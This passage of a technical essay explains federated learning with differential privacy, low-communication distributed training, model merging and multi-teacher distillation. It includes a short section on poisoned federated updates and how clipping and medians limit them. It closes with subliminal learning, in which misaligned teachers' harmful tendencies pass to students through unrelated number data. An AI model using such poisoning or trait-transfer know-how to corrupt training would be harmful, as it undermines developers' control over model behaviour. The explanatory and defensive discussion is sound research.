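$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every possible set of outcomes $S$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. To achieve this, Google clips each phone's update, $\Delta$, to a maximum size $C$, and then adds random noise in proportion to $C$:

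$$\Delta' = \Delta\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\right)$$

The noise hides one phone's contribution, but changes common to thousands of phones add up and remain visible, so more phones allow more noise. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared rounds of 500 phones with rounds of 6,500 that had 13 times as much noise, and the models were about equally accurate.

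At this scale, Gboard could add privacy with almost no loss of accuracy. In live tests of next-word suggestions in American English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, the private models were 0.1% to 0.4% more accurate than the non-private models they replaced, though American users picked the suggestions slightly less often. Smaller groups of users get weaker privacy guarantees. Portugal had about 830,000 eligible phones against Brazil's 16.6 million, and its model used a privacy budget (a measure of how much training may reveal) four times as large, even though it trained for a seventh as many rounds. Outside Gboard, the loss of accuracy can be large. In the experiments in *POPri* (2025), federated learning with differential privacy closed only 10% of the accuracy gap between a fully private model and a non-private one, while a method that used a large language model to write synthetic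 training text closed 68%.

The guarantee is also looser than it sounds. Several of Xu and colleagues' models had an $\varepsilon$ of about 9, which allows some outcomes to be roughly 8,000 times as likely with a person's data as without it. This is a worst-case limit, and the actual leak is probably much smaller.

### What Google does now

By July 2025, every Gboard language model that Google trained on user data used federated learning with differential privacy, as Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated*. Google first trains these models on public or synthetic text. Large language models now write some of the synthetic text, in response to prompts such as a request to imagine messaging family on a phone. Starting from this synthetic text improved next-word accuracy by 22.8% over starting from web pages, but training on real typing data still improved the models significantly.

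*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that Google has put into production. Phones encrypt their training examples and upload them instead of computing updates. Only a sealed area of a server's processor, which the server's operator can't look into, can decrypt the examples. Before uploading anything, a phone checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to use the data. Outsiders can read those programs and confirm that they add the promised noise. The protection depends on the processor, and Daly and colleagues note that current designs have known security limitations.

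Uploading examples takes a phone much less time than training on them. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point over 38 days. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Because the server has all the data before training begins, it can also space out each phone's contributions, which reduces the noise needed for privacy. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months, and its privacy budget was a third as large. Users typed as fast as before.

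Google still calls this federated learning, but in 2024 it broadened its definition of the term, which is now based on users' control of their data instead of where the computing happens. The largest model it has trained this way has 10 million weights, a hundred-thousandth as many as Kimi K2.

### Poisoned updates

A single participant can move a plain average by any amount. Suppose 99 phones each send an update that raises a weight by 1, and an attacker's phone sends one that lowers it by 1,000. The average is a fall of about 9. Clipping every update to a change of at most 2 in either direction would make the average a rise of 0.97, so the clipping that Google does for privacy also limits sabotage. The median would be a rise of 1, the same as without the attacker. The trimmed mean, another robust method, discards the highest and lowest updates before averaging.

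Robust methods can also discard updates from honest users. If 10 phones in 100 belong to people who use a Scots word, their updates might raise its weight by 5 while the others leave it unchanged. The average change is a rise of 0.5, but the median is zero, so the keyboard never learns the word. Secure aggregation makes robust methods harder to use, because a server that receives only the sum can't compute the median or identify which phone sent an outlier.

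In the older system, the phone does the clipping, so a tampered phone could skip it. Bonawitz and colleagues used an Android feature that helps confirm that a phone and its app are genuine. They did not try to stop someone from typing false text into many genuine phones to influence what the keyboard learns. In the newer system, the server computes the updates, so an attacker can't submit one directly and should be limited to supplying false text.

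### One language model at several sites

Ordinary training of a large language model also averages updates. Each group of chips holds an identical copy of the weights and computes a gradient from different text. The groups average their gradients and all apply the same update, so their copies don't drift apart. But they have to exchange data over very fast links at every step, and one broken chip can hold up all the others.

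DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets the groups work alone for longer. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes it as a variant of FedAvg. Each of $M$ learners takes $H$ ordinary training steps, the inner steps, on its own share of the text. The learners then average how far they have moved and use this in an outer step:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{old}}-\theta_m\right),\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\text{OuterOpt}(\theta_{\text{old}},\Delta)$$

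Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the weights all the learners started from, and $\theta_m$ is the weights learner $m$ has reached. The simplest outer step subtracts $\Delta$ from $\theta_{\text{old}}$, which gives the plain average of the learners' weights. DiLoCo does much better with momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so that movement in directions the learners' updates consistently share builds up. Gboard's server used the same kind of momentum in 2018.

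Exchanging weights every $H$ steps instead of every step divides the traffic by about $H$, but it can make the model slightly worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares the two approaches at small scale using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With two machines, ordinary training reached 34.13, while DiLoCo reached 35.35 when the machines synchronised every 128 steps and 36.37 when they synchronised every 512. The DiLoCo runs exchanged 94 and 23.6 gigabytes respectively, against 200,000 for ordinary training, a bigger saving than $H$ alone would explain. With four machines and 128 steps, DiLoCo was slightly better than ordinary training, so differences of about one point may be partly noise.

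The exchanges still came in bursts, and every learner had to wait for the slowest. Streaming DiLoCo spread them out by sending a different piece of the model at each step while training continued. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) deals with the waiting. A central program collects pieces from whichever learners are ready, gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, and sends back the combined result. A learner that breaks down misses some rounds and later rejoins.

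With eight learners training a 5-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens, the method averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. It needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The engineers also simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips in which each chip fails once a year on average, so one fails about every 26 seconds. With the new method, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work and the test scores hardly changed. With a version of ordinary training that can continue without the broken parts, it spent 58%.

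In a test with chips of different speeds, the text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 when the central program went ahead as soon as one learner had reported. Adding a short grace period for more learners to report raised the score to 55.3 without leaving any chips idle. Averaging over one or two learners evidently works less well than averaging over eight.

The largest model in these tests had 9 billion weights, and it too performed as well as one trained the ordinary way. It was less than a hundredth the size of Kimi K2, so the results don't settle whether the method works for the biggest models. Encouragingly, though, the Google team found that DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

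### How well Hinton's picture fits

Developers already train large models much as Hinton describes, using copies that average what they learn. In ordinary training, the copies average after every step. In FedAvg, each copy trains on a few hundred sentences on a phone before averaging. In DiLoCo, each trains for dozens or hundreds of steps in a data centre. The averaged model is still good in both cases. All these methods average many times, so the copies never get far apart.

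The picture is less accurate for copies that learn separately for weeks and average once. McMahan and colleagues cite theoretical work on simple models, where averaging finished learners once can in the worst case produce a model no better than one learner alone, even if all of them have the same kind of data. Extra copies also don't speed up learning in proportion to their number. Averaging 100 phones per round instead of 10 cut the number of rounds from 18 to 16 in the test with mixed digits, and from 206 to 97 in the test with separated digits.

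Averaging also dilutes what only one copy has learned. If one of fifty AI accountants trains on the finance director's rule about equipment and the others don't, the average keeps a fiftieth of that weight change, which may be too little to alter any entry in the books. Bostrom imagined copies that all know whatever any one of them learned in the past hour, but averaging mainly passes on what many copies learned. Differential privacy requires this limit, because a keyboard that suggested a phrase only one person had typed would be leaking it. To share a lesson that only one accountant has received, the firm would do better to collect the corrected invoices and train the shared model on them, much as Google's newer keyboard system collects examples instead of updates.

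## Merging separately trained specialists by combining their weights

Merging combines models once, after each has finished training, whereas federated averaging combines them after every round, which keeps their weights from drifting far apart. The firm from the first section might have one copy of its model trained on supplier invoices and another trained on payroll tax, and want a single model that can do both. Merging requires only the two sets of weights, not the original data, but it normally works only if the copies started from the same model.

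### Why a shared starting point matters

McMahan and colleagues' digit networks averaged badly when they began from different random weights, probably because their units were in different orders. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network computes. Consider a tiny network with two units that returns the size of a number and ignores its sign:

$$f(x)=\max(0,\,w_1x)+\max(0,\,w_2x)$$

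The weights $w_1=1$, $w_2=-1$ and the weights $w_1=-1$, $w_2=1$ work equally well, but their average, $w_1=w_2=0$, returns zero for every input.

Large networks have far more possible orderings. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three layers of 512 units. They wrote programs that reorder one network's units to match another's. After reordering, they could average the weights of two image classifiers that had started from different random weights without raising the loss. On ImageNet, a larger and harder set of photographs, reordering reduced the rise in loss but did not eliminate it.

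Copies of a partly trained network don't need reordering. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) made two copies of an image network at different points in training, finished training each copy with the data in a different order, and averaged their weights in various proportions. When they copied the network at the very start, the averages' error rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest, which recognized handwritten digits. When they copied it after the first 3% of training (for a small network) or 20% (for a larger one), the error hardly rose. So McMahan and colleagues' digit networks, for which shared random starting weights were enough, were probably an easy case.

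Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share all of their original training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found no rise in error between the weights of two such models. They found a clear rise between two models trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned models also stayed much closer together. On one set of photographs, the straight-line distance between their weights was 193, compared with 815 for the models trained from scratch.

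Researchers describe such models as lying in the same "basin", a region of possible weights where the loss stays low along the straight line between any two points. But *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that on language tasks, copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can end up in a few different basins.

### Soups, sums and signs

The simplest kind of merging averages the weights of copies that have all learned the same task. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned an image model on ImageNet 72 times with different training settings. The best copy identified 80.38% of the pictures correctly, and the plain average of all 72 identified 79.97%. The researchers also made a "greedy soup", which starts with the best copy and adds each of the others to the average only if it doesn't lower accuracy on a separate set of pictures.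 The greedy soup scored 81.03%. On unusual images such as sketches, the plain average scored 51.45% and the best copy 47.83%. A merged model takes no more computation to run than one copy, whereas running all 72 and combining their answers would take 72 times as much.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combined models that had learned different tasks. With $\theta_0$ for the base model's weights and $\theta_i$ for each specialist's, they added the weight changes to the base:

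$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_0)$$

The researchers chose the scaling factor $\lambda$ by testing different values. With two image tasks, the merged model kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. With all eight tasks, which ranged from recognising traffic signs to classifying satellite pictures, it kept 91.2%. Subtracting a weight change could also reduce a behaviour. The researchers trained a language model on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

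The weight changes for different tasks were almost perpendicular, so moving the weights along one hardly moved them along another. They overlapped most for similar tasks, such as two that both involved reading digits. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adding the changes together relies on this separation, and that even then the result can be unpredictable, because a network's behaviour is not a simple sum of the effects of its weights.

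When two specialists change the same weight in opposite directions, the changes can cancel out in the merge. The table shows made-up changes to three weights in the invoice and payroll specialists, and the merged change that each of three methods produces.

| Weight | Invoice specialist | Payroll specialist | Average | Sum ($\lambda=1$) | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.20 |
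| Second | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.105 | +0.21 | +0.20 |
| Third | +0.12 | +0.16 | +0.14 | +0.28 | +0.14 |

The two specialists need opposite changes to the first weight, so averaging or adding their changes leaves it almost where it began, and the merged model loses what both had learned there. Averaging also halves the invoice specialist's change to the second weight, although the payroll specialist barely uses that weight. Adding preserves that change but makes the change to the third weight larger than it was in either specialist.

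*TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced a method for handling such conflicts. It first discards the smallest changes, here the +0.01. For each weight, it then adds up the positive and negative changes separately and averages only the group with the larger total. This keeps the invoice specialist's change to the first weight but discards the payroll specialist's.

DARE, a later method, discards some of each specialist's weight changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it keeps a fifth of the changes and multiplies them by five, the expected change to each weight stays the same, but two specialists will both change a given weight only 4% of the time.

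### A law for adding specialists

The largest test of these methods is by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They took Qwen2.5 models in seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, and trained nine specialists from each. Five specialised in branches of mathematics, three in physics, chemistry and biology, and one in coding. The researchers merged all 511 possible groups of specialists at each of the smaller sizes and a random sample of groups at the larger ones, using plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. They tested 10,866 merged models.

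They measured cross-entropy, the usual training loss of a language model. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. The average loss followed a simple formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[L\mid N,k]=L_\infty(N)+\frac{A(N)}{k+b}$$

- $\mathbb{E}[L\mid N,k]$ is the loss, averaged over different groups of $k$ specialists.
- $N$ is the number of weights in the base model.
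- $k$ is the number of specialists in the merge.
- $L_\infty(N)$ is the floor, the loss that the curve approaches as $k$ grows.
- $A(N)$ sets how far above the floor the curve starts.
- $b$ is a small constant, zero or more, that improves the fit when $k$ is small.

If $b=0$, the loss is $A$ above the floor with one specialist and $A/k$ above it with $k$ specialists. Merging $k$ specialists therefore achieves a share $1-1/k$ of the possible improvement over one specialist, which is 50% for two specialists, 80% for five and 89% for nine. Going from five to nine means training almost twice as many specialists for another 9 percentage points.

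Wang and colleagues report that five specialists typically gave 85% of the improvement that nine gave, and six gave 90%. The formula's figures of 80% and 83% are lower because they are percentages of the improvement at the floor. As percentages of the improvement from nine specialists, the formula with $b=0$ would give 90% and 94%. Setting $b$ to about 0.7 matches the reported figures better, and would mean that five specialists give about 70% of the gain available beyond one, and nine about 82%.

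The theory behind the formula is easiest to see with a single weight. Suppose the specialists' changes to it have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $k$ randomly chosen changes also has mean $\mu$, but its variance is only $\sigma^2/k$. If the loss near the base value $w_0$ is a curve with constant second derivative $H$, the expected loss after merging is

$$\mathbb{E}[L]=L(w_0+\mu)+\frac{H\sigma^2}{2k}$$

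The first term is the minimum loss, which is that of a model that has made exactly the average change. The second is the extra loss from the specialists' differences from that average. Averaging more specialists shrinks this term, just as averaging repeated measurements of the same thing shrinks their error.

Larger models had lower floors. With all nine specialists merged, the loss fell from 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.430 at 32 billion, which is equivalent to raising the probability of the right token from about 48% to 65%. The choice of method mattered less. At 32 billion weights, the four methods differed by about 2% once eight specialists were merged.

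After measuring merges of one, two and four specialists, a developer can fit the formula to the results and estimate whether more specialists are worth training. The merged model's loss was close to that of a model trained on all nine subjects together, and merging took almost no computing time beyond that needed to train the nine specialists.

### What happens to each skill

A merged model can have low loss and still lack some of the specialists' skills. Equal weighting dilutes what only one specialist has learned, as it does in federated averaging, so the merged model ends up close to the average of the specialists' changes rather than combining all their skills.

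How much of a specialist's skill the merged model keeps depends on the shape of the loss. Suppose the chemistry specialist's full weight change minimizes the loss on chemistry problems, and the loss rises with the square of the distance from that minimum. A model with a share $s$ of the change then keeps $1-(1-s)^2$ of the improvement.

| Specialists merged | Share of each change | Improvement kept |
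|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 75% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 36% |
| 9 | 1/9 | 21% |
| 50 | 1/50 | 4% |

Merging two specialists can therefore work well even if they have nothing in common, but merging fifty would not. Adding the changes at full strength avoids the dilution but moves the model further from the base. The sum of nine equally large perpendicular changes is three times as large as any one of them, which may take the model out of the basin.

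The loss in the experiment still fell as specialists were added, partly because the tests covered all nine subjects and each specialist had studied only one. The curve shows that a merged model does better than a randomly chosen specialist across all nine subjects, but not that it beats the chemistry specialist at chemistry. The specialists probably also had much in common, because they all trained on worked solutions written by the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and averaging keeps shared learning at full strength. Averaging might help less with specialists in less closely related work. In a further test, though, the researchers added specialists in subjects such as Japanese, Korean and medicine, and merges from this pool of sixteen followed the same curve.

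Prediction loss is also an imperfect guide to whether a model can complete a task. A model can assign a higher probability to most words of a proof and still make the mistake that makes it invalid. When Wang and colleagues tested merged Llama models on ordinary benchmarks, scores rose until the merge included about three specialists, then flattened. The scores were also noisier than the loss, and the researchers do not claim that they follow the formula.

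### Less suitable specialists

Wang and colleagues' specialists were good candidates for merging because they had the same training recipe and clearly separate subjects. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tried merging models that nobody had designed to go together. They downloaded twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four models, which had between 3 and 8 billion weights. Some versions had conflicting purposes. For example, the twelve versions of one Llama model included one trained for safety and another altered to stop it refusing requests.

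Merging all twelve versions by task arithmetic raised the average score on 16 general tests by about one percentage point over the base model, even though three-quarters of the individual versions were worse than the base model. TIES raised the average by only 0.13 points, and two newer methods that reshape the combined change lowered it by 2.4 and 5.4 points. Merging just two versions by task arithmetic beat the base model about half the time. On three of the four base models, the merge of all twelve also beat the best single version.

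These results are less discouraging for a developer who can choose the specialists. When Hitit and colleagues merged specialists in mathematics and medicine, the combined model did almost as well in each subject as a merge of specialists in that subject alone. Their main tests also measured general ability, so they don't show how much of any one specialist's training a merged model kept.

Specialists with separate subjects can still be hard to merge if they have trained for a long time. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six specialists extensively from a shared model with 35 billion weights. The specialists averaged 73.67 in their own areas, compared with 70.10 for the shared model. Plain averaging of the weights recovered 24% of this gain, task arithmetic 37% and TIES 42%. The plain-averaged model was worse than the shared model at general reasoning and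 at business tasks that required tools.

Dilution may explain much of the shortfall. The plain average included the shared model along with the six specialists, so each specialist's change was divided by seven. The calculation behind the table above predicts that 27% of the improvement would remain, close to the measured 24%, although the calculation is for loss, not test scores. Liang and colleagues use the average only as a starting point for distillation, which recovers far more of the improvement.

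### How Cohere built Command A

*Command A* (2025) describes a commercial language model with 111 billion weights that the Canadian company Cohere built by merging specialists in coding, safety, mathematics, languages, long documents and answering questions from retrieved documents.

Cohere first trained one model to follow instructions. It then trained six specialists from that model, each on its own examples, and merged them. It trained six new specialists from the merged model, using reinforcement learning and related methods, and merged those too. Because the second group started from a shared model, the specialists had less time to drift apart than they would have with a single merge at the end. The process resembles two very long rounds of federated averaging.

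The company took a weighted average of the specialists and set each one's share by hand, through trial and error. Giving a specialist a larger share usually improved the model in that specialist's area, but the damage in other areas was much harder to predict. More complicated methods, including task arithmetic, did not do significantly better. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the choice of method makes little difference in large models.

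To find specialists that were harming the others, Cohere's engineers left out one at a time and merged the rest. Some specialists conflicted because their training data differed slightly in style or formatting, as might happen if an invoice specialist and a payroll specialist had learned different layouts for the same ledger. Cohere added a little material from the other areas to each specialist's training, and concluded that keeping the specialists consistent mattered more than making each one as good as possible.

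Specialists trained on short texts became worse at handling long ones. Averaging a specialist's weights with those of the model it came from restored much of the lost ability while keeping the new skill.

The main attraction was that teams could work separately, each with the training method and amount of data that suited its subject. They could also change the balance between skills afterwards without retraining. But Cohere tracked about 500 performance measures, and testing a merged model took far more time and computing than making one. After the second merge, the company had to train the model further to correct faults that merging had introduced and to improve its writing style.

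## Distilling many specialists into one model

Merging recovered at most 42% of what Liang and colleagues' six specialists had gained over the model they came from. The researchers then trained a student that started as the plain average of the specialists' weights. The student answered questions from all six areas, the specialists scored every token of its answers, and training moved it towards what they would have written. After a short second round, it had recovered 97% of the gain. Developers call this multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and several adopted it in 2026 for the last stage of training.

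Training one model with reinforcement learning in several subjects at once means reconciling updates that may compete, as *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) points out, and training it on one subject after another makes the result depend on the order. MNN-Pocket-0.3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, learned from four specialists instead. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that learned from seven.

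### Twelve teachers and one student

The Korean company Upstage distilled twelve specialists into Solar Open 2, a model with 250 billion weights, of which it uses 15 billion for each token. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), three specialists covered reasoning (mathematics, science and code), and five covered agent tasks such as coding and search. The other four covered following instructions, human preferences, safety and knowing when not to answer. Upstage trained each specialist on examples from its area, then by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Each one excelled in its own area but was too unbalanced to release.

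The student then learns from them in a repeated cycle:

1. The software draws a prompt and sends it to the specialist for that subject.
2. The student writes an answer.
3. The specialist reads the answer. At each position, it computes how likely it would be to write each possible next token, given what the student has written so far.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its own probabilities closer to the specialist's.
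5. The changed student answers the next batch of prompts.

The measure of the difference between the two sets of probabilities is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v}p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$, and $q(v)$ is the teacher's. Suppose the AI accountant has written "The $1,500 printer is an" and its vocabulary has only three words.

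| Next word | Student, $p$ | Teacher, $q$ | $p\ln(p/q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| expense | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.235 |
| asset | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.555 |
| investment | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.320 |

If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum falls to 0.045. It reaches zero when they equal the teacher's. Because the student's probabilities weight the sum, the largest penalties are for words to which the student gives a high probability and the teacher a low one, such as "asset" here.

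A real vocabulary is much larger. Solar Open 2's has 196,608 tokens, so some developers, including Motif's, score only the token the student wrote. In the example, that gives a score of −0.47 half the time, 1.39 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The average is still 0.32, but any single score is a poor estimate of it. Upstage and DeepSeek compute the sum over the whole vocabulary. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on a model that handles text and images. In 50 updates, scoring only the written token raised the average test score by 0.5 points. Scoring the 16 likeliest tokens, the 128 likeliest or all of them raised it by 1.7 to 2.0 points, so most of the benefit came from the 16 likeliest.

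Twelve teachers of 250 billion weights each would take up about six terabytes at two bytes per weight, too much to keep on the GPUs at once. Upstage keeps all twelve in ordinary memory and reserves GPU space for one, loading each teacher when there are answers for it to score. The software groups answers by teacher so that it rarely has to swap. Since only one teacher scores each answer, adding a thirteenth would require almost no extra computation for scoring.

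Sending all the probabilities from teacher to student would also be slow. For each position, a teacher instead sends the 4,096 numbers from which its last layer would compute the probabilities, and the student's machines do that final calculation. This takes a 48th of the data.

DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V4 in the same two stages. The technical report on Hugging Face describes more than ten teachers, including separate specialists trained to reason briefly or at length. Distillation entirely replaced the last stage of the previous version's training, which was reinforcement learning on mixed subjects. The software loads the teachers' weights from central storage only when needed.

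### Why copying finished answers works less well

If a developer trains the student directly on answers the specialists have written, instead of on its own attempts, the student sees only situations that the specialists get into. A student that departs from its teacher's path on 1% of tokens has less than a 1% chance of finishing a 500-token answer without departing, and once it departs, it is continuing a text unlike anything it trained on. For example, an AI accountant that has seen only correct ledgers has had no practice at noticing that it entered a figure twice. Researchers call this mismatch between the training text and the student's own writing exposure bias. When the student writes the answers, the teacher scores the student's own mistakes too.

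The scores are also more informative than the pass-or-fail grades common in reinforcement learning. Upstage dropped grades from this stage. A common method has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares their grades. Solar Open 2 wrote only one answer per prompt, so it could cover more prompts with the same effort. Upstage accepted that without grades the student was less likely to surpass its teachers.

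On-policy distillation's measured advantage over copying varies. In Chang and colleagues' tests, a student that began at 67.6 reached 68.6 by training on fixed teacher answers and 69.8 by on-policy distillation. For Liang and colleagues' specialists, a basic on-policy method recovered 30% of the gain, while a comparable method that used the specialists' answers recovered 24%. Chang and colleagues also cite a study of text specialists that shared a base model, in which well-tuned training on teachers' answers matched on-policy distillation. Exposure bias probably does hurt copying, but the rest of the training method can matter more.

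*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) notes that on-policy scoring requires the teacher to judge texts it would never have written, and its advice on how to continue from a confused text may be poor. The teacher may also be wrong about the question. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Whoever Is Right*, trained specialists in chemistry, physics and materials science. The specialist for a question's subject answered correctly only 52.9% of the time, while at least one of the three was right on 65.7% of questions. Sending each question to the specialist for its subject therefore missed a correct teacher about one time in eight. The researchers instead let a specialist comment only on questions it had answered correctly, but this requires questions with known answers.

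### What the student keeps and loses

Upstage's main results compare Solar Open 2 with other companies' models, not with its own specialists. Liang and colleagues do compare their final model with its specialists, which had moved far from the shared model.

| Skill | Shared model | Specialist | Final student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 71.70 | 75.73 | 75.60 |
| Perception | 59.30 | 61.63 | 62.90 |
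| Business tasks with tools | 72.90 | 74.56 | 74.30 |
| Business understanding | 76.94 | 81.33 | 80.90 |
| General reasoning | 75.26 | 79.22 | 78.90 |
| Domain reasoning | 64.50 | 69.57 | 68.80 |

The student scored less than half a point below four of the specialists and 0.77 points below the domain reasoning specialist, keeping 85% of that specialist's gain. It outscored the perception specialist. The specialists' own gains were small, averaging 3.6 points, and most of the tests are internal to the company Kuaishou, so outsiders can't repeat them.

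The basic method did much worse with the same teachers. On business tasks with tools, its student scored 69.26, below the shared model. One possible cause is answer length. Answers averaged 5,400 tokens on those tasks and 1,100 on perception questions, so a plain average over tokens gives a long answer about five times the influence of a short one. Liang and colleagues gave each specialist equal influence instead. They also chose questions that the specialist could answer and the shared model couldn't, and later repeated the ones the student still failed.

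*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Its student was no better than one taught by the best single specialist, because feedback on following instructions dominated the updates and the student gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. Reducing the strength of that feedback helped. But Chang and colleagues found that another method's balancing mechanisms lowered their student's score from 69.0 to 68.5. Their student started closer to its teachers, so there may have been less imbalance to correct.

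### Starting from a merge

In a November 2026 paper, Chang and colleagues mainly studied which weights the student model should start from. They used five specialists derived from the same 30-billion-weight base model. Merging the specialists in equal shares took no training and produced a model that scored 67.6, while the base model needed 200 distillation updates to reach 67.7. They then gave the merged model 50 updates.

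| Skill | Base model | Best specialist | Merge | Merge after 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 58.3 | 72.9 | 67.5 | 71.0 |
| Questions about images | 58.2 | 66.4 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| Documents and charts | 71.8 | 79.6 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Finding items on a screen | 51.3 | 79.7 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| Understanding physical scenes | 51.0 | 56.0 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Average | 58.1 | 70.9 | 67.6 | 69.8 |

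The student kept most of each specialist's lead over the base model, but was still 1.9 points behind in science and mathematics. It beat the physical-scenes specialist because other specialists were better at parts of that subject. The image specialist, for example, scored 48.6 on one test, against 44.2 for the physical-scenes specialist. Merging gave the student some of that ability, and distillation didn't remove it. Another 150 updates didn't improve the student further, although its probabilities kept moving closer to the teachers'.

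The specialists were well suited to merging because two of the five had also trained on several subjects. The merge closed 74% of the gap between the base model and the best specialists, far more than plain averaging did for Liang and colleagues' more distant specialists. Liang and colleagues still found merging useful as a starting point. They measured how many of the student's 32 most likely next tokens were also among the teacher's. In general reasoning, merging raised this overlap from 69% to 75%, which makes the teacher's scores easier to learn from.

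### An earlier student as a teacher

Training a student model to match new teachers can damage abilities that none of them covers. According to Liang and colleagues, NVIDIA addressed this in its Nemotron 3 Ultra model by adding an earlier version of the student as a teacher for those areas. Training then pulls the student's probabilities back towards the earlier version's where they have drifted.

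Liang and colleagues adapted the idea by freezing a copy of the merged model. They gave this copy about a sixth of the new questions in each batch, all of which the original shared model had already answered correctly. The copy was meant to limit drift, so it didn't need to be better than the student.

After this main stage, the student had recovered 91.3% of the specialists' gain. The researchers merged it with the specialists it still lagged behind and trained it for another ten updates. General reasoning rose from 76.76 to 78.90. The old student reduced the damage that new learning did to other skills but didn't eliminate it, as business understanding fell from 81.68 to 80.90 and domain reasoning from 69.69 to 68.80.

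### What distillation costs

Chang and colleagues' 50 updates took 3.7 hours on 24 GPUs, or 89 GPU-hours, which would cost $178 at the $2 per GPU-hour used earlier. Their model uses about 3 billion weights per token, and Solar Open 2 uses five times as many. If Solar Open 2's answers were also ten times as long, because agents' tasks are long, the same number of answers would take about 4,400 GPU-hours and cost $9,000. This is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten, but it is a tiny fraction of the 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek-V3 took to train. Finding a good recipe takes far more compute than using it. Chang and colleagues' experiments took over 60,000 GPU-hours.

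These figures leave out the training of the specialists, each of which needs its own data and reinforcement learning. Distillation can begin only when the specialists are ready. Its updates must then run one after another, because each needs answers from the latest version of the student, which writes them one token at a time. One update took 266 seconds in Chang and colleagues' system, whereas Moonshot could copy all of Kimi K2's finished weights to a cluster in 20 seconds. After distillation, the developer has to test the new student on everything the old one could do. So if one of the fifty AI accountants became a specialist in payroll tax, the others could have its skill within days, but not within the hour that Bostrom imagined.

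### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also learn things from its teacher that nobody meant to teach. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model's traits can pass to another through data with no visible connection to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then train a second copy of the model, which never saw the instruction about cats, on the remaining lists. Afterwards, this copy names cats as its favourite animal more often than before. In one of Nief and colleagues' own tests, the share of replies mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

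Cloud and colleagues found the same with misaligned teachers, which had harmful tendencies that their students picked up from numbers, code or written reasoning. But a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different base. Their explanation depends on the shared starting point, and a simplified version fits in two lines. Suppose the teacher has the student's weights plus a small change $\Delta_T$. For any input, let $J$ be the table of how much each output moves when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, and a small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

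$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

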